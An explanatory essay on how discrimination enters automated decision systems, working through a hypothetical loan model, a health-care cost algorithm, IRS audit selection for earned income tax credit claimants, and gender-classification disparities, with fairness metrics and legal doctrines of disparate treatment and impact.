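# Where discrimination enters automated decisions, from setting the objective to the human response

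## The stages of an automated decision, and what counts as discrimination

Banks, employers, tax agencies and hospitals use automated decision systems to help choose whom to lend to, interview, audit or treat. Most of these systems use machine learning. A program finds patterns in records of past cases, and the organisation uses the patterns to predict something about a new person, such as whether she will repay a loan. Someone then acts on the prediction, or it takes effect automatically.

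Discrimination can enter an automated decision through the choices people make at many stages. A stage is a step in building or using the system where someone makes a choice. The people at risk belong to protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

### A loan system from objective to loan officer

Suppose a bank wants help deciding on personal loans. Suresh and Guttag (2021) follow a similar imaginary lender from data collection to deployment in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. This example adds the choice of an objective at the start and a loan officer at the end.

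The bank's managers want to lend to creditworthy people, but nobody can observe creditworthiness directly. So the managers and the modellers settle on something the bank's records do contain: whether a borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within two years. Creditworthiness is the construct, the thing the bank cares about. The 90-day event, "default" for short, is the target, which the model will predict in its place. They could have picked any late payment, or dollars lost, and each would rank applicants somewhat differently. (A widely used health-care algorithm went wrong at this point, by predicting medical costs in place of medical need.)

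A data team then turns the bank's archive into a table with one row for each past loan. Most columns hold what the bank knew about the borrower at the time, and one holds the label, the value of the target for that loan. The team chooses which years, branches and products to include. It has no labels for people the bank turned away, since they never had a loan to repay.

The modellers use the table to build a scoring model. They choose the type of model, the kind of error that training should minimise, and which of several candidate versions to keep. Suresh and Guttag's example uses 600 of 1,000 past cases to train the model, 100 to compare the versions and 300 for a final test.

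When a new applicant arrives, the bank turns her application form and credit report into inputs for the model, such as income, debts and occupation. Someone has already decided which inputs the model may use. At real lenders, a compliance team often helps make this decision. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US consumer finance. One regulator described "green and yellow and red lists for variables", for those that are usable, those that need study and those that are banned.

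The model returns a score, such as an estimated 31 percent chance of default. Risk managers have set a threshold of 25 percent, above which the system flags the applicant and recommends refusal. A loan officer then makes the final decision, either following the recommendation or departing from it (an override). If the officer lends, the loan eventually becomes a row in the next training table, so decisions at the last stage affect the data used in the early ones.

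The people making these choices may know little about each other's work. Many of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about in interviews keep race and ethnicity data away from the staff who build models and give it only to a separate team that tests for disparities. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the analysis behind the instruction, so they did not know what to change. Business executives decide whether to take the fair-lending team's advice. The interviews cannot establish how common any of this is, since the researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks, but they make it hard to treat "the developer" as one person with one view of the system.

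### The trainer and the screener

The bank has two algorithms, although people usually speak of "the algorithm". *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls them the trainer and the screener. The trainer takes the whole table of past loans, the chosen target and a list of candidate predictors, and produces a scoring rule. The screener is that scoring rule, which takes one applicant's inputs and returns one number.

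Distinguishing the trainer from the screener helps an investigator know where to look. The trainer, not a programmer, sets the weight on each predictor from statistical relationships in the table. A college degree probably gets some weight if graduates performed much better in the past, while handedness gets none if left-handed and right-handed employees performed equally well. People influence the weights by choosing the outcome, the predictors and the past cases that the trainer uses. An auditor who has all of these can run a second training procedure and check whether the resulting model predicts much better than the firm's own, which would suggest that the firm had trained its model carelessly or tampered with it. The auditor can also test the screener by changing one field in an application, running it again and seeing whether the score changes, which is impossible with a human loan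 officer.

Leaving race out of the inputs does not necessarily prevent racial discrimination. Neighbourhood and high school both correlate with race in the United States, so the trainer can give weight to either one as a proxy, or stand-in, for race.

Kleinberg and colleagues go further and hold that three human choices (outcome, predictors and training procedure, which for them includes the training data) account for all the discrimination that the screener can contain. This seems right about the screener, provided the bank has stored the data and both algorithms. They exclude systems that retrain constantly, like web search, because nobody may have kept a snapshot. But "training procedure" then has to include steps such as model compression. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which compressing a model reduced its accuracy most on under-represented examples, with no change to the target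 or the table. The claim also covers only the score, and not the threshold or the loan officer's decision that follow it. Kleinberg and colleagues mention overrides only in passing, as a point where human ambiguity returns.

### Counting the errors

To see whether the system treats two groups alike, the bank needs counts. Suppose it runs a trial, lending to 2,000 applicants regardless of their scores, so that it can later see who defaulted, even among those it would have refused.

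| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Defaulted, not flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Repaid, flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Repaid, not flagged | 810 | 620 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. It is 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent, in group A and 20 percent in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. In group A, the system flagged 90 of the 900 people who repaid, or 10 percent. In group B, it flagged 180 of 800, or 22.5 percent. The system is therefore more than twice as likely to recommend refusing a reliable borrower from group B as one from group A.

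Other comparisons from the same table look better, so whether the bank has a problem depends partly on which comparison is used. The system flags 60 percent of defaulters in each group, and 40 percent of the people it flags in each group default. Approval rates are 85 and 70 percent, a ratio of 0.82. That is just above the 0.8 threshold in the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that US regulators have long used in employment cases.

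Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers. If the risk managers raise it from 25 to 35 percent, the system flags fewer people, so fewer good borrowers are wrongly refused and more defaulters get loans.

Which error counts as a false positive depends on what the model predicts. Suresh and Guttag treat repayment as the positive outcome, so their false positive is a loan recommended to someone who fails to repay, roughly the opposite of the error counted here. A base rate is calculated from records, which may not accurately describe the people in them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that a gap in base rates can come from past injustice or faulty measurement, while testing only the model for fairness means taking the gap as given.

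### Disparity, disparate treatment and disparate impact

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whatever its cause. The gap between 10 and 22.5 percent is a disparity. US law requires more than a disparity to establish discrimination, and it has two main theories of what else is needed.

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. A rule that says "No women may apply" is a clear example. A neutral-looking rule adopted to keep a group out is a harder case, because a court has to ask whether the decision-maker chose the rule because of its effect on the group or merely in spite of it. Statistical accuracy is no defence. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an employer who correctly observes that women leave the workforce more often than men and marks female applicants down for it, which the law forbids. By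 the same reasoning, if A and B were racial groups, the bank could not add points to the risk score of everyone in group B on the ground that group B defaults more.

Disparate impact concerns rules that are neutral in form but burden a protected group more than others. Whoever uses such a rule must justify it. For example, a security firm that requires recruits to run at a certain speed will turn away more women than men, so it must show that the speed is strongly connected to the job. There is usually also the question of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another rule or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

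Lawyers disagree about the purpose of the second doctrine. Some see it as a way to catch hidden bad motives that nobody can prove. Others think it aims to stop practices that keep some groups subordinate, whatever the motive, unless there is a strong reason for them. The disagreement matters for scoring models because a team that picked its target for convenience may have no hidden motive. The first view then gives a court little to work with, while under the second the team still has to justify the result.

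US laws also differ in which kinds of discrimination they prohibit. The equal protection clause of the Constitution prohibits only disparate treatment, while some civil rights statutes also prohibit disparate impact. Courts have interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main lending statute, to prohibit both. By June 2026, as Black and colleagues note, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act. This changes how the agency polices lenders but does not settle what the statute itself prohibits.

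The disparity alone isn't enough to show discrimination, because the count in the trial would look the same whatever the cause. One possible cause is chance. With 20 applicants in each group, flagging three in one and six in the other would give the same 15 and 30 percent as the bank's trial, and could easily be luck. The groups may also differ in the outcome itself. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of students from poorly funded schools, whose college applications may be weaker on average before any admissions officer reads them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that a model can correlate with gender simply because gender correlates with a legitimate, task-relevant feature such as education. Or the system may be at fault, because of a badly chosen target or a skewed table.

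A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that the lender compares predicted default rates for each group with historical ones, and regards a model as low-risk if it does not widen the historical gap between groups. This is reasonable if the historical rates reflect only the borrowers. But if the lender used to charge one group higher interest, the higher charges may have caused some of that group's defaults, and the test would pass a model that carries their effect into new lending decisions.

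Equal selection rates do not rule out discrimination either. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group based on one feature and penalises it based on another, so that the two effects cancel. Selection rates match, but individuals still face different rules depending on their group.

### Why the source matters: the heart-attack model and the hiring model

Suresh and Guttag open their paper with two invented cases. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records contain too few women who had heart attacks, so she collects more of their records and retrains the model, which improves for women. A colleague is building a model to rate applicants for laboratory jobs, using résumés and the scores that human assessors gave to past applicants. His model rates women as suitable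 much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model's results don't change.

The labels in the hiring case were wrong, whereas those in the medical case were right but too few. Suppose the assessors mark women down by *d* points on average, so that a woman of true quality *Y* gets a label of about *Y* − *d*. The model's estimate of a typical woman's score is noisy with ten women in the data and becomes precise with ten thousand, but it is still *d* points too low. More records from the same kind of assessor only make the error more stable. The colleague needs a different label, perhaps a measure of job performance, or assessors who rate differently.

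The repair in the heart-attack example may not work. Men and women with the same condition can show different symptoms, and Suresh and Guttag warn elsewhere in the paper that a single model fitted to everyone may serve one sex badly. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, cite experiments in which enlarging the dataset did not always reduce the disparities.

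They also show how tempting the all-purpose remedy is. One of them gave a 45-minute lecture on how each stage can cause harm to a graduate class of 37 students, all already trained in machine learning. The students then had half an hour to diagnose a system in a field of their choice. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more comprehensive data. A team working on child welfare suggested choosing the training cases at random. This was a single classroom exercise under time pressure, but the teams made the same mistake as the hiring colleague.

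### How researchers have divided the pipeline

If the remedy depends on the source of discrimination, it helps to have a list of possible sources, and researchers have drawn up many. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), the starting point for much of the legal debate, identifies five mechanisms: defining the target and its labels, the training data, the selection of features (inputs), proxies for protected traits, and masking, which is deliberate discrimination hidden behind a model. Kleinberg and colleagues' three choices are another such list.

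Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of bias. Historical bias comes from data that accurately reflect an unjust world. Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some people, and measurement bias comes from labels or inputs that poorly represent what they are meant to measure. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones, and learning bias comes from training choices that widen gaps in performance. Evaluation bias comes from test data that differ from the people the system will be used on, and deployment bias comes from uses its builders did not plan for.

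*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) lists seven stages that also cover generative AI, which produces text and images. They include pre-training (learning general patterns from huge collections of data) and fine-tuning (adapting the result to a task).

| | What to predict | Data and inputs | Training and testing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barocas and Selbst | Target and labels | Training data, features, proxies | No separate entry | No separate entry |
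| Kleinberg and colleagues | Outcome | Predictors; training data | Training procedure | Overrides, in passing |
| Suresh and Guttag | Inside measurement bias | Historical, representation, measurement | Aggregation, learning, evaluation | Deployment |
| Black and colleagues, 2023 | Viability, problem formulation | Collection, preprocessing | Modelling, testing and validation | Deployment and monitoring |
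| Maghool and Ceravolo | No separate stage | Collection, feature engineering | Pre-training, fine-tuning, training | Deployment, post-deployment |

All five lists include data, and they differ most in the first and last stages. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) found the same pattern in nine published taxonomies. All nine covered data, modelling and deployment, but only five had a stage for formulating the problem, and only two had one for monitoring the system after launch.

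A framework can discuss a choice without giving it a stage of its own. Suresh and Guttag cover the choice of target under measurement bias, with the example of a college that reduces "successful student" to grade average. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, puts the same choice under "biased process". Maghool and Ceravolo write that bias can arise from problem formulation onwards, though their table of stages begins with data collection. If a choice isn't listed separately, a team working down the list may never stop to ask about it. The threshold is easy to miss in this way. Suresh and Guttag describe the step from score to recommendation in their loan system, but name no source of harm for it.

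The 2023 list from Black and colleagues covers the early stages most fully of the five. It includes a viability assessment, which the other four omit, to determine whether a model would improve on the existing way of deciding at all. The same researchers collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found that only about 300 dealt with a concrete cause of unfairness at a particular stage. Most of those concerned statistical modelling. Few covered viability, deployment, monitoring or problem formulation, the stage at which the invented bank chose its 90-day target.

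## Choosing what the system should predict

The invented bank chose the 90-day event as its target because it was in the archive, and nobody checked how closely it followed creditworthiness. An organisation usually starts with a goal, such as keeping chronically ill patients out of hospital, and turns it first into a construct (medical need) and then into a target (medical cost). Each step rests on an assumption. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) points out that many programmes of extra medical care assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Choosing patients is purely a prediction problem only if that assumption is true.

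A target can be a poor measure of the construct without hurting one group more than another. Suppose a patient's cost *C* equals need *N* times a factor *k*. If *k* is 0.8 for everybody, costs understate need by a fifth, but ranking patients by cost still puts them in order of need. The ranking puts one group at a disadvantage when *k* differs between groups. Suppose *k* is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and a hospital admits everyone with a predicted cost of 10 or more. Patients in group A qualify at a need of 10, but patients in group B qualify only at a need of 10 / 0.8 = 12.5. The hospital therefore turns away a patient from group B with a need of 12 but admits a healthier patient from group A with a need of 10.

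Even if the model forecast every patient's costs exactly, the two entry points would still be 10 and 12.5. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no error in either group.

A disparity can also arise when the target covers only part of the construct. If an agency wants to find all unpaid tax but trains its model to predict only one type of mistake, the group that makes more of those mistakes gets more audits, even if it owes less in total.

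### Medical cost in place of medical need

The health-care algorithm mentioned earlier is a real version of the 80 percent example. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined roughly 100,000 of its yearly risk scores, all for insured patients. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, along with age and sex but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The health system used the scores to choose patients for a care management programme, which gives extra help to people with complex needs. It automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the primary care doctors of anyone above the 55th to consider it.

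Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Autor gives the case to students as a puzzle, asking what could be going wrong when race is not an input and the same score corresponds to the same average outcome for both groups. The hint is to consider which outcome the system predicts, which is spending.

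Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health instead of spending and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more chronic conditions, higher blood pressure, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis, which looks more like late care than a smaller need for care. Possible reasons include transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

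The researchers simulated a correction to measure how much this affected the programme. They replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, which shows how far the ranking by cost was from a ranking by illness. A hospital that retrained its model on a better target would probably see a smaller change, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of chronic conditions, which a model can only predict.

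They also trained three new models that differed only in their target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The patients in the cost model's top 3 percent accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending, compared with 12.1 percent for those in the chronic-conditions model's top 3 percent. That was the largest difference in performance between the models, so a hospital would lose little by changing the target unless it wanted to forecast total spending.

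Avoidable cost would have been a closer target than total cost, even for a hospital that only wanted to save money. Some hospitals might defend total cost, since the programme exists partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. But total cost includes a great deal that no care manager can change. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, these programmes increase spending on primary care and home help, and work mainly by preventing emergencies.

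### Cost targets since 2019

The same team later developed a corrected algorithm with fairer and more accurate predictions, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which also notes that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) has reviewers ask, when the model is being defined, whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains that this has to happen early because cost reliably measures how much care people use. Cost would therefore pass a conventional validity test, and reviewers who start after training may never question it.

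Such documents don't oblige a vendor to change anything. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that researchers still often use spending or the number of visits to measure health, because health itself is hard to measure.

When a model predicts a convenient target in place of the construct, giving it more information can make it worse at predicting the construct. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, using arrest as the target and crime as the construct. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little to do with how often they offend, the person in that neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences for the same number of arrests, and so is less likely to offend again. But the police are more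 likely to arrest that person again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a rule for models that are linear in the extra input. If, holding the other inputs fixed, the extra input correlates with the target in one direction and with the construct in the other, leaving it out gives better predictions of the construct. Applying the rule requires guessing the correlation with the construct, because nobody observes the construct. In their test on 25,918 felony cases, they had real data on later arrests (the target) but had to simulate the crimes (the construct). The usual advice to include every available input holds when the target differs from the construct only by random, independent error.

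### Tax audits and race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses models to help decide whose tax returns to audit. The details are confidential, and the agency does not record taxpayers' race. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) had access to about 148 million returns for 2014 and the results of about 780,000 audits. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

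The range is wide because they had to estimate race. From a taxpayer's first name *F*, surname *S* and census block group *G* (a neighbourhood of roughly 600 to 3,000 people), they calculated

Pr(Black | *F*, *S*, *G*) ∝ Pr(*F* | Black) × Pr(*S* | Black) × Pr(*G* | Black) × Pr(Black)

and scaled the result so that the probabilities of being Black and non-Black add up to 1. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true, but using the neighbourhood alone gave much the same results.

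They then turned the probabilities into audit rates in two ways. One splits each taxpayer between the groups, so that someone with a 70 percent probability counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This blurs the groups together and makes the gap look too small if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits those who are in fact Black more often. The other fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black and reads off the difference between 0 and 1. It makes the gap look too large if people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits for some other reason, such as low income. In symbols, let *D* be the true gap, *Y* whether the IRS audits someone, *B* whether that person is Black and *b* the estimated probability:

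- splitting gives *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)
- the line gives *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both were positive. The splitting method gave audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The fitted line gave a gap of 1.34 points.

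Most of the disparity comes from people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up the pay of low- and moderate-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to workers who owe no tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a taxpayer with three or more children, each of whom had to be a relative living with the taxpayer for more than half the year. The IRS audits claimants more than other people, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim, but this difference in claiming accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. About 70 percent comes from the disparity among claimants, although that share ranges from 32 to 83 percent under other ways of dividing up the gap.

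Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Software selects most of these returns without using race as an input, so the researchers are confident that disparate treatment was not the cause. Unpaid tax doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every level of unpaid tax.

### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

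To test whether the target was responsible, Elzayn and colleagues needed returns whose true errors they knew. The IRS normally finds errors only on returns it has chosen to audit (the selective labels problem), but it also runs a research programme that audits randomly chosen returns nearly line by line. This programme audited almost 72,000 returns between 2010 and 2014. The researchers took the EITC returns from this sample, ranked them by different targets, and simulated auditing the top 1.45 percent, which was the real audit rate for claimants. They did this twice for each target, once with the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, and once with the predictions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

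| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

These rates use the splitting method. Changing the target reverses the gap, with the same population, budget and type of model.

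This is because the two targets pick out different mistakes. The largest overclaimed credits mostly come from taxpayers claiming children they are not entitled to claim. The research audits found such an error on an estimated 26.6 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16.3 percent of others'. Elzayn and colleagues did not study why, but they suggest that marriage rates play a part, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner and helps support the partner's child often cannot claim that child.

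The largest amounts of total unpaid tax come from people who hide business income, some of whom appear poor enough for the credit only because they have hidden so much. Hidden income has no upper limit, but an overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit. The returns that ranked highest on overclaimed credits owed $9,595 on average, of which $8,191 was overclaimed credits. Those that ranked highest on total unpaid tax owed $22,578, of which only $3,909 was overclaimed credits. The people hiding the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants were more likely than others to owe moderately large amounts, but an agency that audits 1.45 percent of returns reaches only the top of the ranking.

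Nobody outside the government can read the IRS's formula, so the researchers had to infer its target. Public documents describe the main selection program, the Dependent Database, as a search for people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The model the researchers trained on overclaimed credits also produced audit rates close to the real ones for both groups. This evidence makes a good case that the target contributed to the gap, though not that it was the only cause.

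Choosing returns by predicted total unpaid tax would make each audit more expensive. The IRS spent $369.70 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other EITC return, because most audits of credit claims consist of letters asking for documents. The share of audits that go to returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent, and the cost of auditing claimants would rise nearly tenfold. But returns chosen this way owed $10,164 on average, compared with $5,952 for those chosen by predicted overclaims. The IRS would therefore find about $4,200 more per audit for at most $350 in extra cost, although the tax figures are what auditors would assess, before appeals and uncollected debts. In the short run, the IRS has a limited number of staff who can examine business accounts, so it would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

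### Whether tax is owed, or how much

A team that has decided which kind of unpaid tax matters still has to choose between predicting whether someone owes it and predicting how much. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90 percent chance of owing $500 and another has a 40 percent chance of owing $20,000. A model that predicts whether tax is owed ranks the first taxpayer higher. A model that predicts the amount estimates $450 for the first and $8,000 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

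In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested this choice on the same research audits. They looked at taxpayers of all incomes and compared income groups, not races. Each model could select 0.644 percent of taxpayers for audit, about 1.1 million people a year. They counted a taxpayer as owing tax if the shortfall was more than $200.

| Model | Predicts | Tax found | Audits finding $200 or less | Audit costs |
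|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

Linear discriminant analysis is a simple, old method similar to what the IRS has historically used. Replacing it with a random forest cut the share of fruitless audits by almost three quarters but halved the tax found. The more flexible model was better at finding people who almost certainly owed something. These people mostly had low-to-middle and middle incomes, and the model selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Errors on high-income returns are larger but harder to predict with confidence, so a model that ranks people by certainty does not select those returns.

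When the random forest predicted the amount instead, audits moved towards people with high incomes and the tax found more than tripled. Changing the target did more than adding fairness constraints to the original one. When Black and colleagues trained a random forest to select the same share of those who owed tax in every income group, the tax found fell to $0.69 billion and the richest taxpayers still received too few audits. But at these rates, predicting the amount would also put about 260,000 people a year through an audit that found little or nothing, compared with about 40,000 under the random forest that predicted whether tax was owed.

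Predicting amounts also has an advantage in tax found only if the limit is on the number of audits rather than their total cost. Audits in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. With a budget of $125 million, which the researchers estimate was roughly the IRS's average in those years, audits chosen by the model that predicted amounts found $2.2 billion, and those chosen by the random forest that predicted whether tax was owed found $3.7 billion. Choosing returns by tax found per dollar spent raised the total to around $20 billion, but almost all the audits were then of people with low incomes, whichever model made the predictions.

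The racial gap in audit rates among EITC claimants depended on which kind of unpaid tax the model was built to detect. Elzayn and colleagues found no sign that it also depended on whether the model predicted the chance of underpayment or the amount.

### When an agency chooses a narrower goal

The IRS could reply that stopping improper credit payments is a legitimate goal in itself, and that its target fits this goal. In *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, IRS officials gave two reasons for auditing so many claimants. These audits are quick and narrow, so the IRS can do more of them, and claims for the credit have a high rate of improper payments (around 25 percent by official estimates). Federal law also requires the IRS to report on these payments. In 1997, House Republicans and the Clinton administration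 agreed to keep funding the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement.

This defence is serious but limited. An elected government may decide that a dollar wrongly paid out matters more than a dollar of tax not collected, and audit data can't prove it wrong. Low cost is also an advantage, since the cheapest audits did well under a fixed budget. These reasons might justify auditing many EITC claimants, but when Elzayn and colleagues accounted for audit costs in choosing among those claimants, the two targets still produced opposite racial gaps. The cost is also low partly because the IRS chooses to audit low-income people by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission.

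The law gives the IRS more discretion than the defence suggests. It requires the agency to measure improper payments, which takes some random audits. But as Elzayn and colleagues read it, Congress has not told the IRS to prioritise overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax, so the agency chose that priority and can change it.

The narrower goal would explain a little over half of the gap between Black and other claimants. Choosing returns by true overclaimed credits, the best any agency could do for that goal, gives a gap of 1.08 percentage points, while the real gap was 1.96 points. The rest must have other causes, such as prediction errors that fall unevenly by race.

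The IRS's measure of success also differs from the goal. The agency tries to keep down its no-change rate, the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. GAO found that the IRS counts an audit as a success when the taxpayer never answers the letter or sends an insufficient reply. One study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75 percent of EITC mail audits went against the taxpayer because the reply was missing or insufficient or the mail was undeliverable. The IRS's own research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it may end up selecting people who don't answer letters. GAO recommended leaving these cases out of the no-change rate, and the IRS agreed.

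This argument is possible only because a model needs an explicit target. Kleinberg and colleagues call it a luxury to be able to ask whether the outcome was appropriate, since a human decision-maker's objective has to be guessed. In the tax case, outsiders had only part of that luxury because they had to work out the target from public documents and simulations.

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that the agency might shift from auditing the earned income tax credit (EITC) to "broader tax issues". That September, the IRS (2023) announced that it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for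 Tax Administration found that the IRS had started 53 percent fewer EITC audits that year, down from 183,607 to 86,521. The reduction spares many people an audit, but it doesn't by itself change the ratio of audit rates between Black claimants and others.

Two pilot programmes test new ways for the IRS to choose among claimants. One uses a new machine-learning model that still looks for people who don't qualify for refundable credits. On the 2014 figures, even a perfect model of that kind would leave a gap of about 1.1 percentage points. The other tries a different target by looking for errors in the business expenses of people who claim the EITC or other refundable credits. It uses audits by mail, which could lower the cost of the broader approach. TIGTA found that, as of May 2025, the agency had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

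The studies can estimate whom each target would select, how much tax the audits would find and what they would cost the IRS. They can't determine how much weight to give the burden on a family whose refund the IRS holds during an audit, or whether leaving small overclaims alone would encourage more of them. IRS officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic group. To apply that principle, the IRS must first decide whether "noncompliance" means wrongly claimed credits or all unpaid tax.

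## How past cases become training data

After choosing a target, an organisation usually takes its labels from records it kept for another purpose, such as treating patients or making arrests. These records can disadvantage a group in four ways.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict an illness. It has complete and accurate records for 1,000 patients from group A, of whom 200 are ill. Its records for group B might look like any of these:

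| Mechanism | Records for group B | Rate in the records | True rate | Would more records of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | 20 patients, 4 of them ill | 20%, but by luck could have been 5% or 40% | 20% | Usually |
| Label error | 1,000 patients; doctors diagnosed 120 of the 200 who were ill | 12% | 20% | No |
| Historical bias | 1,000 patients, 300 of them ill after years in worse housing | 30% | 30% | No |
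| Selective labels | Results for the 300 patients whom doctors chose to test, 120 of them ill | 40% | 20% | No |

### Too few examples of a group

If a share *p* of a group is ill, the rate calculated from *n* patients typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This error is 1.3 percentage points for the 1,000 patients from group A and 8.9 points for the 20 from group B. Halving the error takes four times as many patients.

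Training can make this worse, because most models minimise the average error over all records. If group B supplies only 5 percent of the records and group A the rest, a change that lowers group A's error rate by 1 percentage point reduces the average error even if it raises group B's rate by 18.

Records often come from places that don't represent the people a system will be used on. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs used to train image classifiers. About 45 percent of the pictures come from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India, and a classifier trained on them was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan. In the Spanish health project that Arias-Duart and colleagues examined, most participants lived in cities, where the hospitals were, and one study took its patients from a private hospital.

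The best-known measurements concern software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In their 2018 study Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. According to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, the products misclassified 35 percent of darker-skinned women, 12 percent of darker-skinned men, 7 percent of lighter-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Testing a finished product can't prove that a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training photographs caused these differences, though that was the obvious explanation. Outsiders rarely know what data a company used for training, and *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (2026) still criticises Amazon and Face++ for disclosing too little about theirs.

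Researchers who train their own models can vary the training photographs. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of classifier on three datasets, the last of which they built themselves to even out the numbers across age, race and gender. The share of Black women whom the classifier recognised as women rose from 55 percent with the first dataset to 65 percent with the second and 72 percent with the third. For white women it fell from 83 to about 79 percent, so the gap narrowed from 28 percentage points to about 7.

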